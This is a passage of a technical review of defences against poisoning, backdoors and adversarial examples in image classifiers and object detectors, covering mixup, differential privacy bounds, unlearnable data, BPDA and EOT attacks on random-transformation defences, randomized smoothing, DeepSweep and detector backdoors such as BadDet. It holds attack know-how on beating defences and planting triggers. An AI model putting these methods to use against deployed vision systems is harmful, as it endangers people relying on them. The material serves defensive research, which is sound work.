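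The claim in the paper's title of protection "without an accuracy tradeoff" roughly holds for ordinary mixup, CutMix and cutout, which lose about half a point of clean accuracy. Four-way mixup and MaxUp, the two that stopped the basic attack, lose 4.6 and 6.0 points. Both still compare well with adding noise to the training gradients, which lowered accuracy by more than 10 points at the stronger setting.

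Many of the smaller differences in the table could be chance. Each run gives a yes or a no, so a success rate p measured over 20 runs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{20}},$$

or about 11 points when p is near 50%. The gap between CutMix and mixup under the adaptive attack is 12 points, less than the standard error of the difference (about 15). The drop from 90% to 20% with MaxUp is far too large to be chance.

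Some cells are probably based on fewer than 20 runs. Twenty runs can only produce multiples of 5%, but 81.25% is 13 out of 16, and *DP-InstaHide* gives mixup's 72% as 72.73%, which is 8 out of 11.

Against CutMix, the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the basic one, 60% compared with 75%. Borgnia and colleagues suggest this is because the attacker can't predict where the rectangle will fall. But an attacker who knows the defence can still use the basic attack, so 75% is the safer estimate of the attack success rate against CutMix.

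The effect of mixing on other targeted attacks varies widely. *DP-InstaHide* tests two that use the network's internal features, the numbers it computes from an image before choosing a class. Poison Frogs alters training images until their features match those of the target image. Mixup and CutMix each cut its success rate from 80% to 5%. Convex Polytope surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images, and its success rate fell only from 95% to 70% with mixup and to 50% with CutMix.

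On ImageNet, two-way mixup cut the success rate of Witches' Brew from 90% to 50%, and four-way mixup cut it to 30%. Each figure comes from ten runs.

### The guarantee behind DP-InstaHide

*DP-InstaHide* also tries to prove that mixing protects against poison. It uses differential privacy, which limits how much any single training image can influence the result. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one image, and M is the random procedure that produces the augmented images. M is differentially private at level $\epsilon_{DP}$ if, for every set U of possible outcomes,

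$$P[M(D)\in U]\le e^{\epsilon_{DP}}\,P[M(D')\in U].$$

A smaller $\epsilon_{DP}$ means a stronger guarantee. (It is unrelated to the attack budget ε.)

The method averages k images with equal weights and adds Laplace noise of scale σ to every colour value. For T augmented images, the paper proves that

$$\epsilon_{DP}\le\frac{T}{k\sigma}.$$

Averaging more images therefore allows less noise for the same guarantee. An earlier theorem connects this to poisoning. If J is a non-negative measure of how far the model is from the attacker's goal, then an attacker who changes l images can reduce its expected value to no less than

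$$J(D')\ge e^{-l\,\epsilon_{DP}}\,J(D).$$

With realistic numbers, the bound is too weak to rule anything out. For 50,000 original and 50,000 augmented images, four-way mixing, and noise of σ = 16/255, the paper's exact formula gives an $\epsilon_{DP}$ of about 210. This is far better than the 256,000 without mixing, but the bound still allows an attacker with one poisoned image to reduce J by a factor of about $10^{91}$.

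The calculation also favours the defence. The proof assumes that the colour values of any two images differ by at most 1 in total, but two CIFAR-10 images can differ by up to 3,072 when each value is scaled from 0 to 1. Making fresh copies in every epoch increases T as well.

The experimental results are stronger than the theoretical guarantee. Borgnia and colleagues report that MaxUp combined with Laplace noise of 16/255 completely stopped an adaptive Witches' Brew attack. The theorem doesn't cover MaxUp, so a better attack could still defeat this defence.

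### Adversarial training adapted to poison

Geiping and colleagues replaced random mixing with poison made during training. The defender doesn't know which image the attacker has chosen, so the method rehearses the attack on random ones. For each batch of training images, the software does the following:

1. It splits the batch at random, with about 75% of the images playing the part of poison and the rest the part of targets.
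2. It picks a wrong label for the targets, namely the most common label among the poison images.
3. It runs five steps of a real poisoning attack, changing the poison images so that training on them would push the targets towards the wrong label.
4. It trains the model on both groups with their original labels.

The model learns to classify the targets correctly even when the same batch contains fresh poison. Mixup is a special case of this training, equivalent to training against an attacker who overlays a faint copy of the target image on the poison. CutMix corresponds to training against patches cut from natural images.

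In the main test, the attacker knew the defence and prepared the poison on a model trained with it. Witches' Brew succeeded in 90% of runs against ordinary training and in none of 20 against the defended model. An attack that works 14% of the time would still fail in all 20 runs about one time in 20, so the result doesn't rule out occasional success. The defence lowered clean accuracy from 92.01% to 88.32% and lengthened training from 16 minutes to 4 hours 14 minutes.

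The defence loses less clean accuracy than four-way mixup or MaxUp and appears to resist adaptive attacks better. It also generalises reasonably well to other attacks. Training against Witches' Brew cut the success rate of MetaPoison, which uses a different approximation, from 69.5% to 10%.

Defences that need less computation can work better when the victim retrains only a network's last layer. In that setting, an attack called Bullseye Polytope always succeeded against ordinary training, and training on simulated poison cut its success rate to 10%. Two filters that remove suspicious images before training cut it to zero in under ten minutes, with clean accuracy above 91%. However, the researchers gave one filter the number of poisoned images, which a real defender wouldn't know. Such filters do worse when the victim trains a whole network. In *DP-InstaHide*, the Witches' Brew attack still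 succeeded in 95% of runs against one of these filters and 30% against the other.

### Unlearnable data

Poison that makes a dataset useless for learning can also serve as protection. People who don't want companies to train on their photographs can add a faint perturbation to every image before publishing it. *Unlearnable Examples* introduced a version called error-minimising noise. It adjusts the perturbation to make each image easier for a network to classify, solving

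$$\min_\theta\min_{\delta}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i,\theta),y_i\big).$$

The victim's network can then reach a low training loss from the noise alone and learns little about the objects. *Availability attacks create shortcuts* explains that this works so well because, for the attacks it studied, a simple linear rule can sort the perturbations by class almost perfectly. It also shows that artificial patterns with this property are just as harmful and take seconds to generate for ImageNet, instead of dozens of hours.

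*Unlearnable Examples* (2021) reports that such noise resists the familiar augmentations cutout, mixup and CutMix. Mixup has the same problem here as with a whole poisoned class, because it weakens the noise and the label together. Adversarial training worked better, reaching 85% clean accuracy, compared with 94.95% for ordinary training on clean images.

Simple compression also works against unlearnable data. In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) tested greyscale conversion, JPEG and reduced bit depth against 12 kinds of such data, and restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to 81.73% on average. No single operation works against every kind. According to *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023), JPEG fails against error-minimising noise, and greyscale fails against linearly separable patches of colour.

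*Learning the Unlearnable* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) used stronger distortions. Its method, UEraser, shuffles the colour channels, warps the picture with fractal patterns and applies TrivialAugment. Early in training, it makes five versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. If the model can still predict a version's label easily, that version has probably kept the shortcut, so training on the hardest version helps to remove the shortcut. UEraser-Lite makes only one version. The table shows accuracy on clean test images after training entirely on unlearnable CIFAR-10 images; ordinary training on clean images gives 94.78%.

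| Perturbation | Ordinary training | Best compression | Adversarial training | UEraser-Lite | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 21.24% | 78.05% | 86.24% | 90.78% | 93.38% |
| Error-minimising, hardened against adversarial training | 33.12% | 80.78% | 49.17% | 85.49% | 91.02% |
| Hypocritical (made with a pretrained network) | 72.12% | 84.77% | 88.90% | 85.67% | 87.59% |
| Linearly separable | 14.95% | 82.71% | 80.15% | 84.92% | 85.07% |
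| Autoregressive (made without the dataset) | 12.04% | 84.67% | 81.28% | 92.08% | 93.16% |

Most of the recovery comes from the distortions rather than the search for the hardest version, since UEraser-Lite is within 6 points of UEraser in every row. The results for the hardened noise show the advantage of making changes larger than the attacker's perturbation budget. That noise was designed to remain effective under adversarial training, whose changes are also small, but large changes in colour and shape made it ineffective.

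Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, reran UEraser with different training settings on six kinds of unlearnable CIFAR-10. Accuracy ranged from 83.88% to 90.21%, compared with 91.93% when trained on clean images. This supports the original result, though accuracy on error-minimising noise was almost 10 points lower than in the original paper. The choice and order of operations also affected accuracy, with fractal warping followed by colour shuffling reaching only 69.24% on that noise.

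In the same paper, the researchers tried to learn a better policy by training a network on error-minimising data and searching 17 operations for combinations that raised its loss. The learned policy reached 80.0% on that data but only 22.10% on autoregressive noise, while random choices from the same operations reached 48.01%. UEraser's fixed recipe scored higher on both, at 83.88% and 89.36%. A policy tuned to one shortcut may leave another intact, so broad random distortion is safer when the defender doesn't know what the data contains.

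Data owners can also prepare for augmentation. *ARMOR* (2025) designs its perturbations around the augmentations the victim is likely to use. In one test, the researchers protected five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and trained a model with augmentation. Accuracy on the protected classes was 26.19% with error-minimising noise and 7.40% with ARMOR, while accuracy on the other five stayed above 96% in both cases.

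Newer perturbations still don't reliably protect the data owner. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) proposes a new one but finds that two countermeasures restore more than 80% accuracy for every type tested. These are the compression method and AVATAR, which cleans the images with a diffusion model.

The victim has the advantage of acting last, since the owner must choose the perturbation before publishing the images. The victim can then try different augmentations and check each resulting model on a few clean photographs. This check works because unlearnable data sharply lowers accuracy on clean images. It would not help against a backdoor or a targeted attack, which can leave clean accuracy almost unchanged even when the augmentation has failed.

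## Transforming images at inference as well as in training

Augmentation during training changes what a model learns, but it doesn't remove an attacker's changes from the images the model later receives. A defender can also transform each incoming image before the model processes it. A random shift or blur may disrupt an attack that depends on precise pixel values or on a trigger in one corner, while leaving a stop sign recognisable.

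Transforming images at inference changes clean images too, and a model that wasn't trained on transformed images makes more mistakes on them. In DeepSweep, Qiu and colleagues tested a published defence that flips every incoming image. On a backdoored road-sign classifier, flipping cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 98.5% to 0.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 96.0% to 53.5%. The usual remedy is to train or fine-tune the model on the same transformations used at inference.

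If the transformation is random, the defender can classify several transformed copies and average the results. With n copies and random transformations $t_1,\dots,t_n$, the class scores are

$$g(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F\big(t_i(x),\theta\big),$$

and the answer is the class with the highest average. Each copy needs its own pass through the network. A detector would also have to move the predicted boxes back to their places in the original picture and match them up between copies. Classifiers avoid this complication, and Qiu and colleagues tested both FenceBox and DeepSweep only on classifiers.

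### Gradients hidden from the attacker

Many early defences of this kind seemed to work because they obstructed the attacker's calculations. Rounding pixel values, for example, leaves PGD without a useful gradient because the rounded value stays constant between jumps. On average, however, the rounded value rises at the same rate as the original, so an attacker can apply the rounding when computing the model's output but treat it as having a slope of 1 when computing the gradient. Each step is then slightly wrong, but many steps together still go roughly the right way. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

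Random transformations pose a different problem for the attacker, because a gradient computed for one random crop may not work for the next. The attacker can average the gradients over many randomly drawn transformations, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT) that is also used to make adversarial patches. A perturbation that works for most draws will probably also work for the defender's.

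Athalye and colleagues tested these ideas on nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference, all presented as resistant to an attacker who knows the model. Seven relied on hidden or misleading gradients, and the researchers broke six completely and the seventh partly.

Two of the broken defences transformed ImageNet images at inference. Guo and colleagues tried cropping, bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, along with two methods that rebuild parts of the image. The strongest methods kept accuracy above 60% in their tests. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% using the smallest perturbation budget that Guo and colleagues considered.

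Xie and colleagues enlarged each 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. The strongest attack they tested left the model with 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Yet the sizes and positions allow only about 12,500 outcomes. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0% by averaging over random draws. They counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong on all ten draws used to test it.

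Adversarial training withstood the new attacks much better. The model trained with PGD kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255, and the attacks did not disprove the original claims for the method.

Athalye and colleagues also list checks for hidden gradients. An attack that takes more steps, knows more about the model or has a larger budget should do at least as well as a weaker one. An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, since it could replace the whole image. Random guessing should not find errors that a gradient-based attack misses. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably stuck and the measured robustness is too high.

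### FenceBox's fifteen transformations

FenceBox appeared two years later, with transformations meant to withstand these newer attacks. Its designers ruled out retraining because of the cost, so the defence depends on how well an existing model can classify the transformed images. The tests used 100 ImageNet images that an Inception V3 classifier had labelled correctly. Each attack aimed to make the classifier assign a specific wrong label, chosen at random.

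The table gives accuracy in per cent. For PGD, the researchers computed the perturbation on the unprotected model and then applied the transformation, so only BPDA was adapted to the defence. Both attacks could change colour values by up to 0.05 (root mean square) on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 levels out of 255.

| Method | What it does | Clean | PGD | BPDA | Attacker's label under BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
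| None | – | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Stochastic affine | Shifts, rotates and rescales | 98 | 66 | 73 | 0 |
| Random crop | Cuts out a window and stretches it | 98 | 72 | 75 | 0 |
| Random padding | Places the picture at random in a larger grey frame, then shrinks it | 96 | 76 | 60 | 4 |
| Elastic transform | Moves pixels by smoothly varying random amounts | 95 | 69 | 61 | 0 |
| Grid distortion | Stretches or squeezes the spaces between grid lines | 95 | 73 | 52 | 1 |
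| Feature distillation | JPEG with rounding adapted to neural networks | 97 | 77 | 39 | 27 |
| Bit-depth reduction | Keeps 3 of 8 bits | 92 | 62 | 0 | 100 |
| Random JPEG | One random quality for the picture | 93 | 76 | 26 | 47 |
| Random WebP | The same with WebP compression | 94 | 78 | 21 | 48 |
| SHIELD | A random JPEG quality for each block | 93 | 76 | 14 | 65 |
| Motion blur | Smears pixels along a random line | 92 | 63 | 30 | 29 |
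| Glass blur | Blurs and swaps nearby pixels | 83 | 70 | 4 | 84 |
| Gaussian noise | Adds noise of random strength | 94 | 76 | 26 | 39 |
| Coarse dropout | Removes a few small boxes | 94 | 1 | 6 | 70 |
| Pixel deflection | Replaces some pixels with neighbours | 96 | 0 | 3 | 91 |

Thirteen of the fifteen methods restored most labels when the attack did not account for the method used. The exceptions were coarse dropout and pixel deflection, probably because they leave most of the perturbation in place. Coarse dropout removes at most eight boxes of 8 × 8 pixels, or 0.6% of a 299 × 299 pixel image.

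Under BPDA, the compression, blur and noise methods lost most of their effect, and bit-depth reduction lost all of it. The five geometric methods did much better. Qiu and colleagues credit the randomness of these methods, but this version of BPDA was also poorly suited to attacking them, because it treated each pixel of the transformed picture as nearly identical to the pixel at the same position in the original. A shift or a stretch moves the pixels, so the attacker was changing the wrong ones. EOT accounts for this movement, and it cut accuracy with grid distortion to 9% and produced the attacker's chosen label on 82% of pictures.

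The last column also makes the defences look stronger than they are. With grid distortion under BPDA, of every 100 pictures, 1 received the attacker's label, 52 received the correct label and 47 received some other wrong label. Those errors would be enough for an attacker who only wants a stop sign to go unrecognised. Qiu and colleagues did not test attacks that aim for any wrong label, which are easier to carry out.

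#### Combining two methods

Grid distortion was weak against averaging and feature distillation was weak against approximation, so Qiu and colleagues combined the two defences. An attack using both BPDA and EOT left accuracy at 58% and produced the attacker's chosen label on fewer than 7% of images.

They then tried a cruder attack, which averaged over the distortion and ignored the compression. After 50 rounds, both accuracy and attack success stood at 40%. An attack that uses less knowledge of the defence should not do several times better than one that uses more, so the combined attack was probably not working properly. Repeating the compression slowed the crude attack down:

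| Defence | Rounds to reach 30% success | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation once, plus grid distortion | 38 | 59 | 7,424 |
| Distillation twice, plus grid distortion | 83 | 538 | Over 10,000 |
| Distillation three times, plus grid distortion | 216 | Over 10,000 | Over 10,000 |

Qiu and colleagues consider the attack impractical because it requires so much computation. Athalye and colleagues had already rejected such reasoning. They argued that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust, and that evaluations should allow attackers at least several thousand steps. The crude attack also handled compression by trial and error, so its slow progress against three rounds of compression is weak evidence of how an attacker with a good approximation of the gradient would perform.

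### Random transformations under a stronger attack

Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) went further than FenceBox's pairs by applying a large random selection of transformations in random order. Raff and colleagues, who published it in 2019, claimed robust accuracy 24 times higher than that of earlier defences. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at ε = 16/255.

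Raff and colleagues had trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation so that their attack could take gradients through the imitation. Against this kind of attack, the rebuilt BaRT kept 52.32% accuracy. When Sitawarin and colleagues used exact gradients for the transformations that had them, accuracy fell to 25.24%. Even an attack that treated the transformations as if they did nothing was stronger than the one using imitations, reducing accuracy to 36.49%.

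The imitations were bad partly because their design let each output pixel depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, while a crop of a 224-pixel image can move pixels much farther. Several transformations ran in sequence, so one bad imitation could spoil the gradient for the whole sequence.

BaRT might have been weak because its settings were badly chosen, so Sitawarin and colleagues searched automatically for the best probability and strength for each transformation. To test each combination of settings, they trained a model and attacked it. They limited the search to transformations with usable gradients, which made the results easier to trust.

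Random transformations make gradient estimates noisy, which slows an attacker's progress. The same study also developed a stronger attack that reduced this noise and carried information over from one step to the next. On Imagenette, the tuned defence had an accuracy of 89.04% on clean images and 70.79% under the standard EOT attack, but only 6.34% under the new one.

The table compares it with adversarial training, using ε = 16/255 for Imagenette and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. TRADES is the variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the model's predictions under attack.

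| Model | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.41% | 0.00% | 95.10% | 0.00% |
| Random transformations | 89.04% | 6.34% | 81.12% | 29.91% |
| Random transformations with adversarial training | 88.83% | 8.68% | 80.69% | 41.30% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 78.25% | 37.10% | 81.90% | 45.30% |
| TRADES | 87.43% | 33.19% | 81.26% | 46.89% |

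On CIFAR-10, the random transformations protected the model, though less than adversarial training did at about the same clean accuracy. Combining the two did worse than adversarial training alone. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute this to weak adversarial examples in training, because the training attack ran for 50 steps, whereas their attack needed more than a thousand before it stopped improving.

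AutoAttack, the standard test for ordinary models, badly overstated how well the random defence works, leaving it with 85.46% accuracy on Imagenette. AutoAttack usually stops working on a picture at the first misclassification, but that may be the result of one unlucky random draw, and the next draw may well give the right answer. A good AutoAttack score is therefore weak evidence for any defence that involves chance.

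These figures average over random draws, but an appearing attack needs to work only once. If a false speed-limit sign fools a randomised model in 7% of frames, and frames are again assumed to be independent, the probability that it succeeds at least once in 30 frames (about one second of video) is $1-0.93^{30}$, or 89%.

### Randomised smoothing, which comes with a proof

Randomised smoothing also combines answers from random copies, but no attack below a certain size can change its result, however clever the attacker is. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and takes a vote:

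$$\hat F(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ P\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Here f is the underlying classifier. If the leading class gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up gets $p_B$, the winner stays the same for every perturbation with an $\ell_2$ size below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

as *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) sets out. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\approx 2.33$. The runner-up cannot have more than $1-p_A$ of the votes. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) uses this to obtain a simpler and sometimes smaller radius. Writing p for $p_A$, it is

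$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

A perturbation δ slides the whole cloud of noisy copies sideways. The attacker does best if the classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the slide, because then the largest possible share of votes changes sides. Even in that case, the leading class keeps a share of

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as δ is smaller than R. Nothing in the argument depends on the size or design of the network.

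Training on noisy images lowers only the average error. Taking a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image at inference turns that average accuracy into worst-case protection, because a few misclassified copies cannot change the majority. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) concludes that the defender only needs to make the underlying classifier accurate on noisy images. The direct way to do that is to train it with Gaussian noise as augmentation.

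#### How much the guarantee covers

With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the noise typically moves each colour value by about 64 of the 255 levels. If 99% of the noisy copies receive the same label, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 picture, this allows a change of

$$\frac{0.58}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx 0.0015,$$

or about 0.4/255 per value. An attacker who changes every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation of size 12.2, which is 21 times the radius. To cover it with the same 99% vote, σ would have to be about 5.2, and noise that strong would bury the picture. On a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, the same radius of 0.58 allows 2.7/255 per value, because it is spread over fewer values.

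The guarantee does not cover stickers and patches. Changing a single pixel from white to black changes three colour values by 1 each, a perturbation of size $\sqrt{3}\approx 1.7$, which already exceeds the radius of 0.58. The result of the vote may still stay the same, but the proof does not guarantee it.

The defender must also estimate p by sampling. To be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99, the defender needs 688 noisy copies in a row with the same label. At 30 frames per second, that would be more than 20,000 passes through the network every second. The proof also guarantees only that the answer will not change, so it applies equally to a stop sign that the model misclassified to begin with.

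Researchers have tried to loosen some of these limits. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work that combined the noise with adversarial training and achieved the largest $\ell_2$ radii at the time. It also describes work that varies the noise by direction, so the protected region need not be a ball. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) discusses denoised smoothing, which cleans the noisy copies before passing them to an existing classifier and so avoids training a model from scratch.

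### DeepSweep's search for a defence against backdoors

Backdoors give the defender an advantage that adversarial examples do not, because the model responds only to the trigger it learned in training and to patterns close enough to it. If a transformation at inference damages that trigger, the attacker cannot simply compute a new one for each image, as PGD does with perturbations. The defender can also fine-tune the model, which may weaken its response to the trigger.

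DeepSweep (2021) combines the two measures and chooses the transformations by testing them on models with known backdoors. Three backdoors guided the search: a watermark across celebrity photographs, a small optimised pattern in the corner of CIFAR-10 images, and an invisible perturbation over whole CIFAR-10 images. The search went as follows:

1. Apply each of the library's 71 functions separately to 200 clean images and 200 images with the trigger, for each backdoored model.
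2. Discard every function that fails to keep clean accuracy above 70% on all three models.
3. Rank the rest by average ASR and keep the best six.
4. Apply all six to 10,000 clean images, and fine-tune each backdoored model on the results for five epochs.
5. Try the possible combinations of the six on incoming images, and choose the one with the lowest ASR.

The six functions were a stochastic affine transformation, an optical distortion, random shrinking with padding, and three kinds of median filter. None was enough by itself; the best, the affine transformation, left an average ASR of 58.3%. For incoming images, the search selected a lighter combination of two median filters and the affine transformation.

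#### Why it needs both stages

Qiu and colleagues tested the stages separately. Each cell gives ASR first and clean accuracy second, in per cent.

| Defence | Invisible perturbation | Corner pattern | Watermark on faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5 / 90.0 | 99.0 / 89.5 | 100 / 96.0 |
| Six functions at inference only | 42.0 / 61.0 | 13.5 / 64.5 | 36.0 / 40.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 39.0 / 78.5 | 11.0 / 80.0 | 0.0 / 90.0 |
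| Fine-tuning, then six functions at inference | 20.5 / 79.0 | 8.0 / 80.5 | 1.0 / 84.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then three functions at inference | 18.0 / 81.0 | 8.0 / 82.5 | 1.0 / 91.0 |

Without fine-tuning, applying the six functions at inference made the model much less accurate, because it had not learned to recognise such heavily altered pictures. On the celebrity photographs, accuracy fell by more than half. Fine-tuning restored most of the lost accuracy.

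Fine-tuning alone removed the watermark backdoor completely, but when the trigger on the celebrity photographs was a coloured square, it left the ASR at 100%. Using both stages reduced the ASR to 1.5%. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot tell whether fine-tuning alone will be enough.

The lighter policy's lower ASR against the invisible perturbation (18.0% compared with 20.5%) could easily be due to chance, because each figure comes from 200 images. Its higher accuracy on the watermarked faces (91.0% compared with 84.0%) is more convincing.

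#### Results on eight backdoors

Qiu and colleagues then applied the finished defence to five backdoors they had not used in the search. An all-to-all attack moves each class to the next one on the list instead of using a single target.

| Backdoor | Used in search? | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible perturbation, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 98.5% | 18.0% | 90.0% | 81.0% |
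| Corner pattern, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 99.0% | 8.0% | 89.5% | 82.5% |
| Watermark, faces | Yes | 100% | 1.0% | 96.0% | 91.0% |
| Watermark, CIFAR-10 | No | 100% | 4.5% | 83.0% | 78.5% |
| Coloured square, CIFAR-10 | No | 100% | 4.0% | 88.0% | 78.0% |
| Coloured square, faces | No | 100% | 1.5% | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| White square, road signs | No | 98.5% | 3.5% | 96.0% | 90.5% |
| White square, all-to-all, CIFAR-10 | No | 67.0% | 2.0% | 87.5% | 76.5% |
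| Average | | 95.4% | 5.3% | 90.7% | 83.1% |

The paper contains two inconsistencies. In its main results table for the unseen backdoors, the CIFAR-10 watermark row repeats the figures for the invisible perturbation, so the watermark figures above come from the paper's comparison with other defences. For the all-to-all attack, the paper reports both an ASR of 2.0% with 76.5% accuracy and an ASR of 3.0% with 67.0% accuracy after the defence. The published average uses the better set. With the worse one, average accuracy would be 81.9% and the average ASR would hardly change.

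The defence does not seem to be tailored to the three backdoors used in the search, because the average ASR on the five unseen ones was only 3.1%. However, four of those five put a square in the bottom right corner, and a trigger in a fixed corner is easy to disturb. On the celebrity photographs with the coloured square, flipping alone matched DeepSweep's ASR of 1.5% and kept higher accuracy, 91.5% compared with 87.0%.

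DeepSweep's main advantage was that it worked against a wider range of backdoors. Flipping left an average ASR of 41.7% across all eight. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it, left 38.9%, even with the attacker's target labels supplied in the cases where it could not have found them.

Losing 7.6 points of clean accuracy would be hard to accept in a road-sign classifier. The defence also needs 10,000 clean images, equivalent to 90% of the celebrity collection's 11,070 training images. With that many, a defender could reasonably discard the suspect model and train a new one.

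Qiu and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack. They think such an attack is possible but difficult, because the attacker cannot predict the random transformations. Xie and colleagues also relied on randomness, and their defence failed completely. A backdoor attacker could design the poison around DeepSweep's published transformations, so its average attack success rate of 5.3% applies only to attackers who have not done this. The average also excludes semantic triggers.

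### Crops and flips during backdoor repair

Fine-tuning on clean images is a common way to repair a backdoored classifier, and ordinary augmentation can determine whether the repair works. *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense* (Yue, Xia and colleagues, 2022) compared five repair methods on CIFAR-10 models, with and without random crops and horizontal flips. Each method had access to 2,500 clean images, or 5% of the training data.

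The effect was largest for Neural Attention Distillation (NAD). This method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the clean images, then trains the backdoored model to focus on the same parts of each picture as the copy. Against a backdoor with a 3 × 3 trigger in the corner, NAD without augmentation left the ASR at 91.08%. With crops and flips, the ASR was 5.14%, and clean accuracy fell from 82.84% before the repair to 81.20%.

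The backdoored model probably already classifies the 2,500 clean images well, so training on them unchanged would change its weights little. Cropped and flipped copies produce new errors, and correcting them probably changes the weights enough to disturb the backdoor. The crops and flips cannot have damaged the trigger, because the clean images contain none.

Other repair methods benefited less. These are the success rates of the sinusoidal backdoor after each repair, compared with 99.03% before:

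| Repair method | Without crops and flips | With crops and flips |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 96.67% | 68.17% |
| NAD | 84.32% | 6.81% |
| I-BAU (trains against simulated triggers) | 75.39% | 72.51% |
| Neural Cleanse | 50.39% | 17.33% |
| Yue and colleagues' own method | 1.66% | 3.56% |

Yue and colleagues' method reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to process images the same way with or without it. The method hardly needs augmentation, but it lowered clean accuracy on this backdoor by about 11 points, compared with about 3 for NAD with crops and flips.

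Adding crops and flips to the original training on poisoned data did not prevent the sinusoidal backdoor, which still succeeded 97.87% of the time. However, the resulting model was far easier to repair. When the repair also used augmentation, plain fine-tuning cut the attack success rate to 2.59% and I-BAU cut it to 1.36%. Augmentation may not account for all of the improvement, because these models also trained for 100 epochs instead of 50.

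## Backdoors in object detectors

In classifiers, CutMix makes some simple backdoors fail most of the time, and DeepSweep's transformations cut the average success rate of eight backdoors to 5.3%. Whether ordinary augmentation protects detectors in the same way is an open question. None of the detector experiments described below trains the same model on the same poisoned images with and without an ordinary augmentation such as flips, mosaic or colour changes. The experiments do show how backdoors behave in detectors, which gives some idea of what augmentation would have to overcome.

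The CutMix result may not carry over to object detectors. CutMix probably works by varying the weight of the attacker's label when the trigger is present, but a detector's labels are attached to boxes. If an attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign and relabels its box "speed limit", mosaic augmentation moves the sign, the sticker and the false label together, and the label keeps its full weight.

*AnywhereDoor* (Lu, Shan and colleagues, 2025) explains why attacks designed for classifiers weaken on detectors. Many detectors process regions of an image separately, so each region may contain only a fragment of a large trigger. Some classes also dominate the training data. PASCAL VOC, for example, has 21 times as many people as buses. Finally, an image with a poisoned chair may also contain a correctly labelled person, so it trains the model on the attack for one class and on the correct output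 for another.

Lu and colleagues avoided these problems by controlling the whole training process and tiling a small, faint pattern across the image. On PASCAL VOC, their trigger for removing every object from a Faster R-CNN's output succeeded 97.5% of the time, and clean mAP fell only from 55.9 to 53.1. Removing a single chosen class was harder, with an average success rate of 54.1% on COCO. Such a pattern suits an attacker who can alter the camera's digital images, but not one who can only put a sticker on a sign.

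### A false label beside the true one

Most later work on detector backdoors builds on BadDet, an attack published in 2022. One version pastes a small trigger onto an object in a training image and changes the class of that object's box to one the attacker chooses. When Dunnett and colleagues re-tested it on COCO with a blue square as the trigger, the FCOS detector assigned the attacker's class to 99.45% of objects with the square. It also detected the true class for 75.94% of them, so at least 75% of the objects received both labels. Faster R-CNN still detected the true class for 44.74% of objects, and DINO, a transformer-based detector, did so for 58.34%.

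Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer, a backdoored detector can report both the original class and the attacker's class for the same object, because non-maximum suppression often runs separately for each class and leaves both boxes in place. Whether a car then stops depends on the software that receives the two labels, which the attack success rate (ASR) does not measure. Dunnett and colleagues therefore add a true detection rate (TDR), the share of triggered objects for which the detector still finds the original class. Evaluating a defence also requires both figures, because it could stop a detector from labelling a stop sign as a speed limit sign and still leave the stop sign undetected.

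The ASR can also include errors unrelated to the trigger. Liezenga and colleagues poisoned a small dataset of tanks, military trucks and civilian cars with a version of BadDet that relabels every object in an image. With 30% of the training images poisoned, the highest ASR on YOLOv3 was 28.9%. At 40% it reached 52.2%, but the detector's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on clean images fell from 94.2% to 71.5%.

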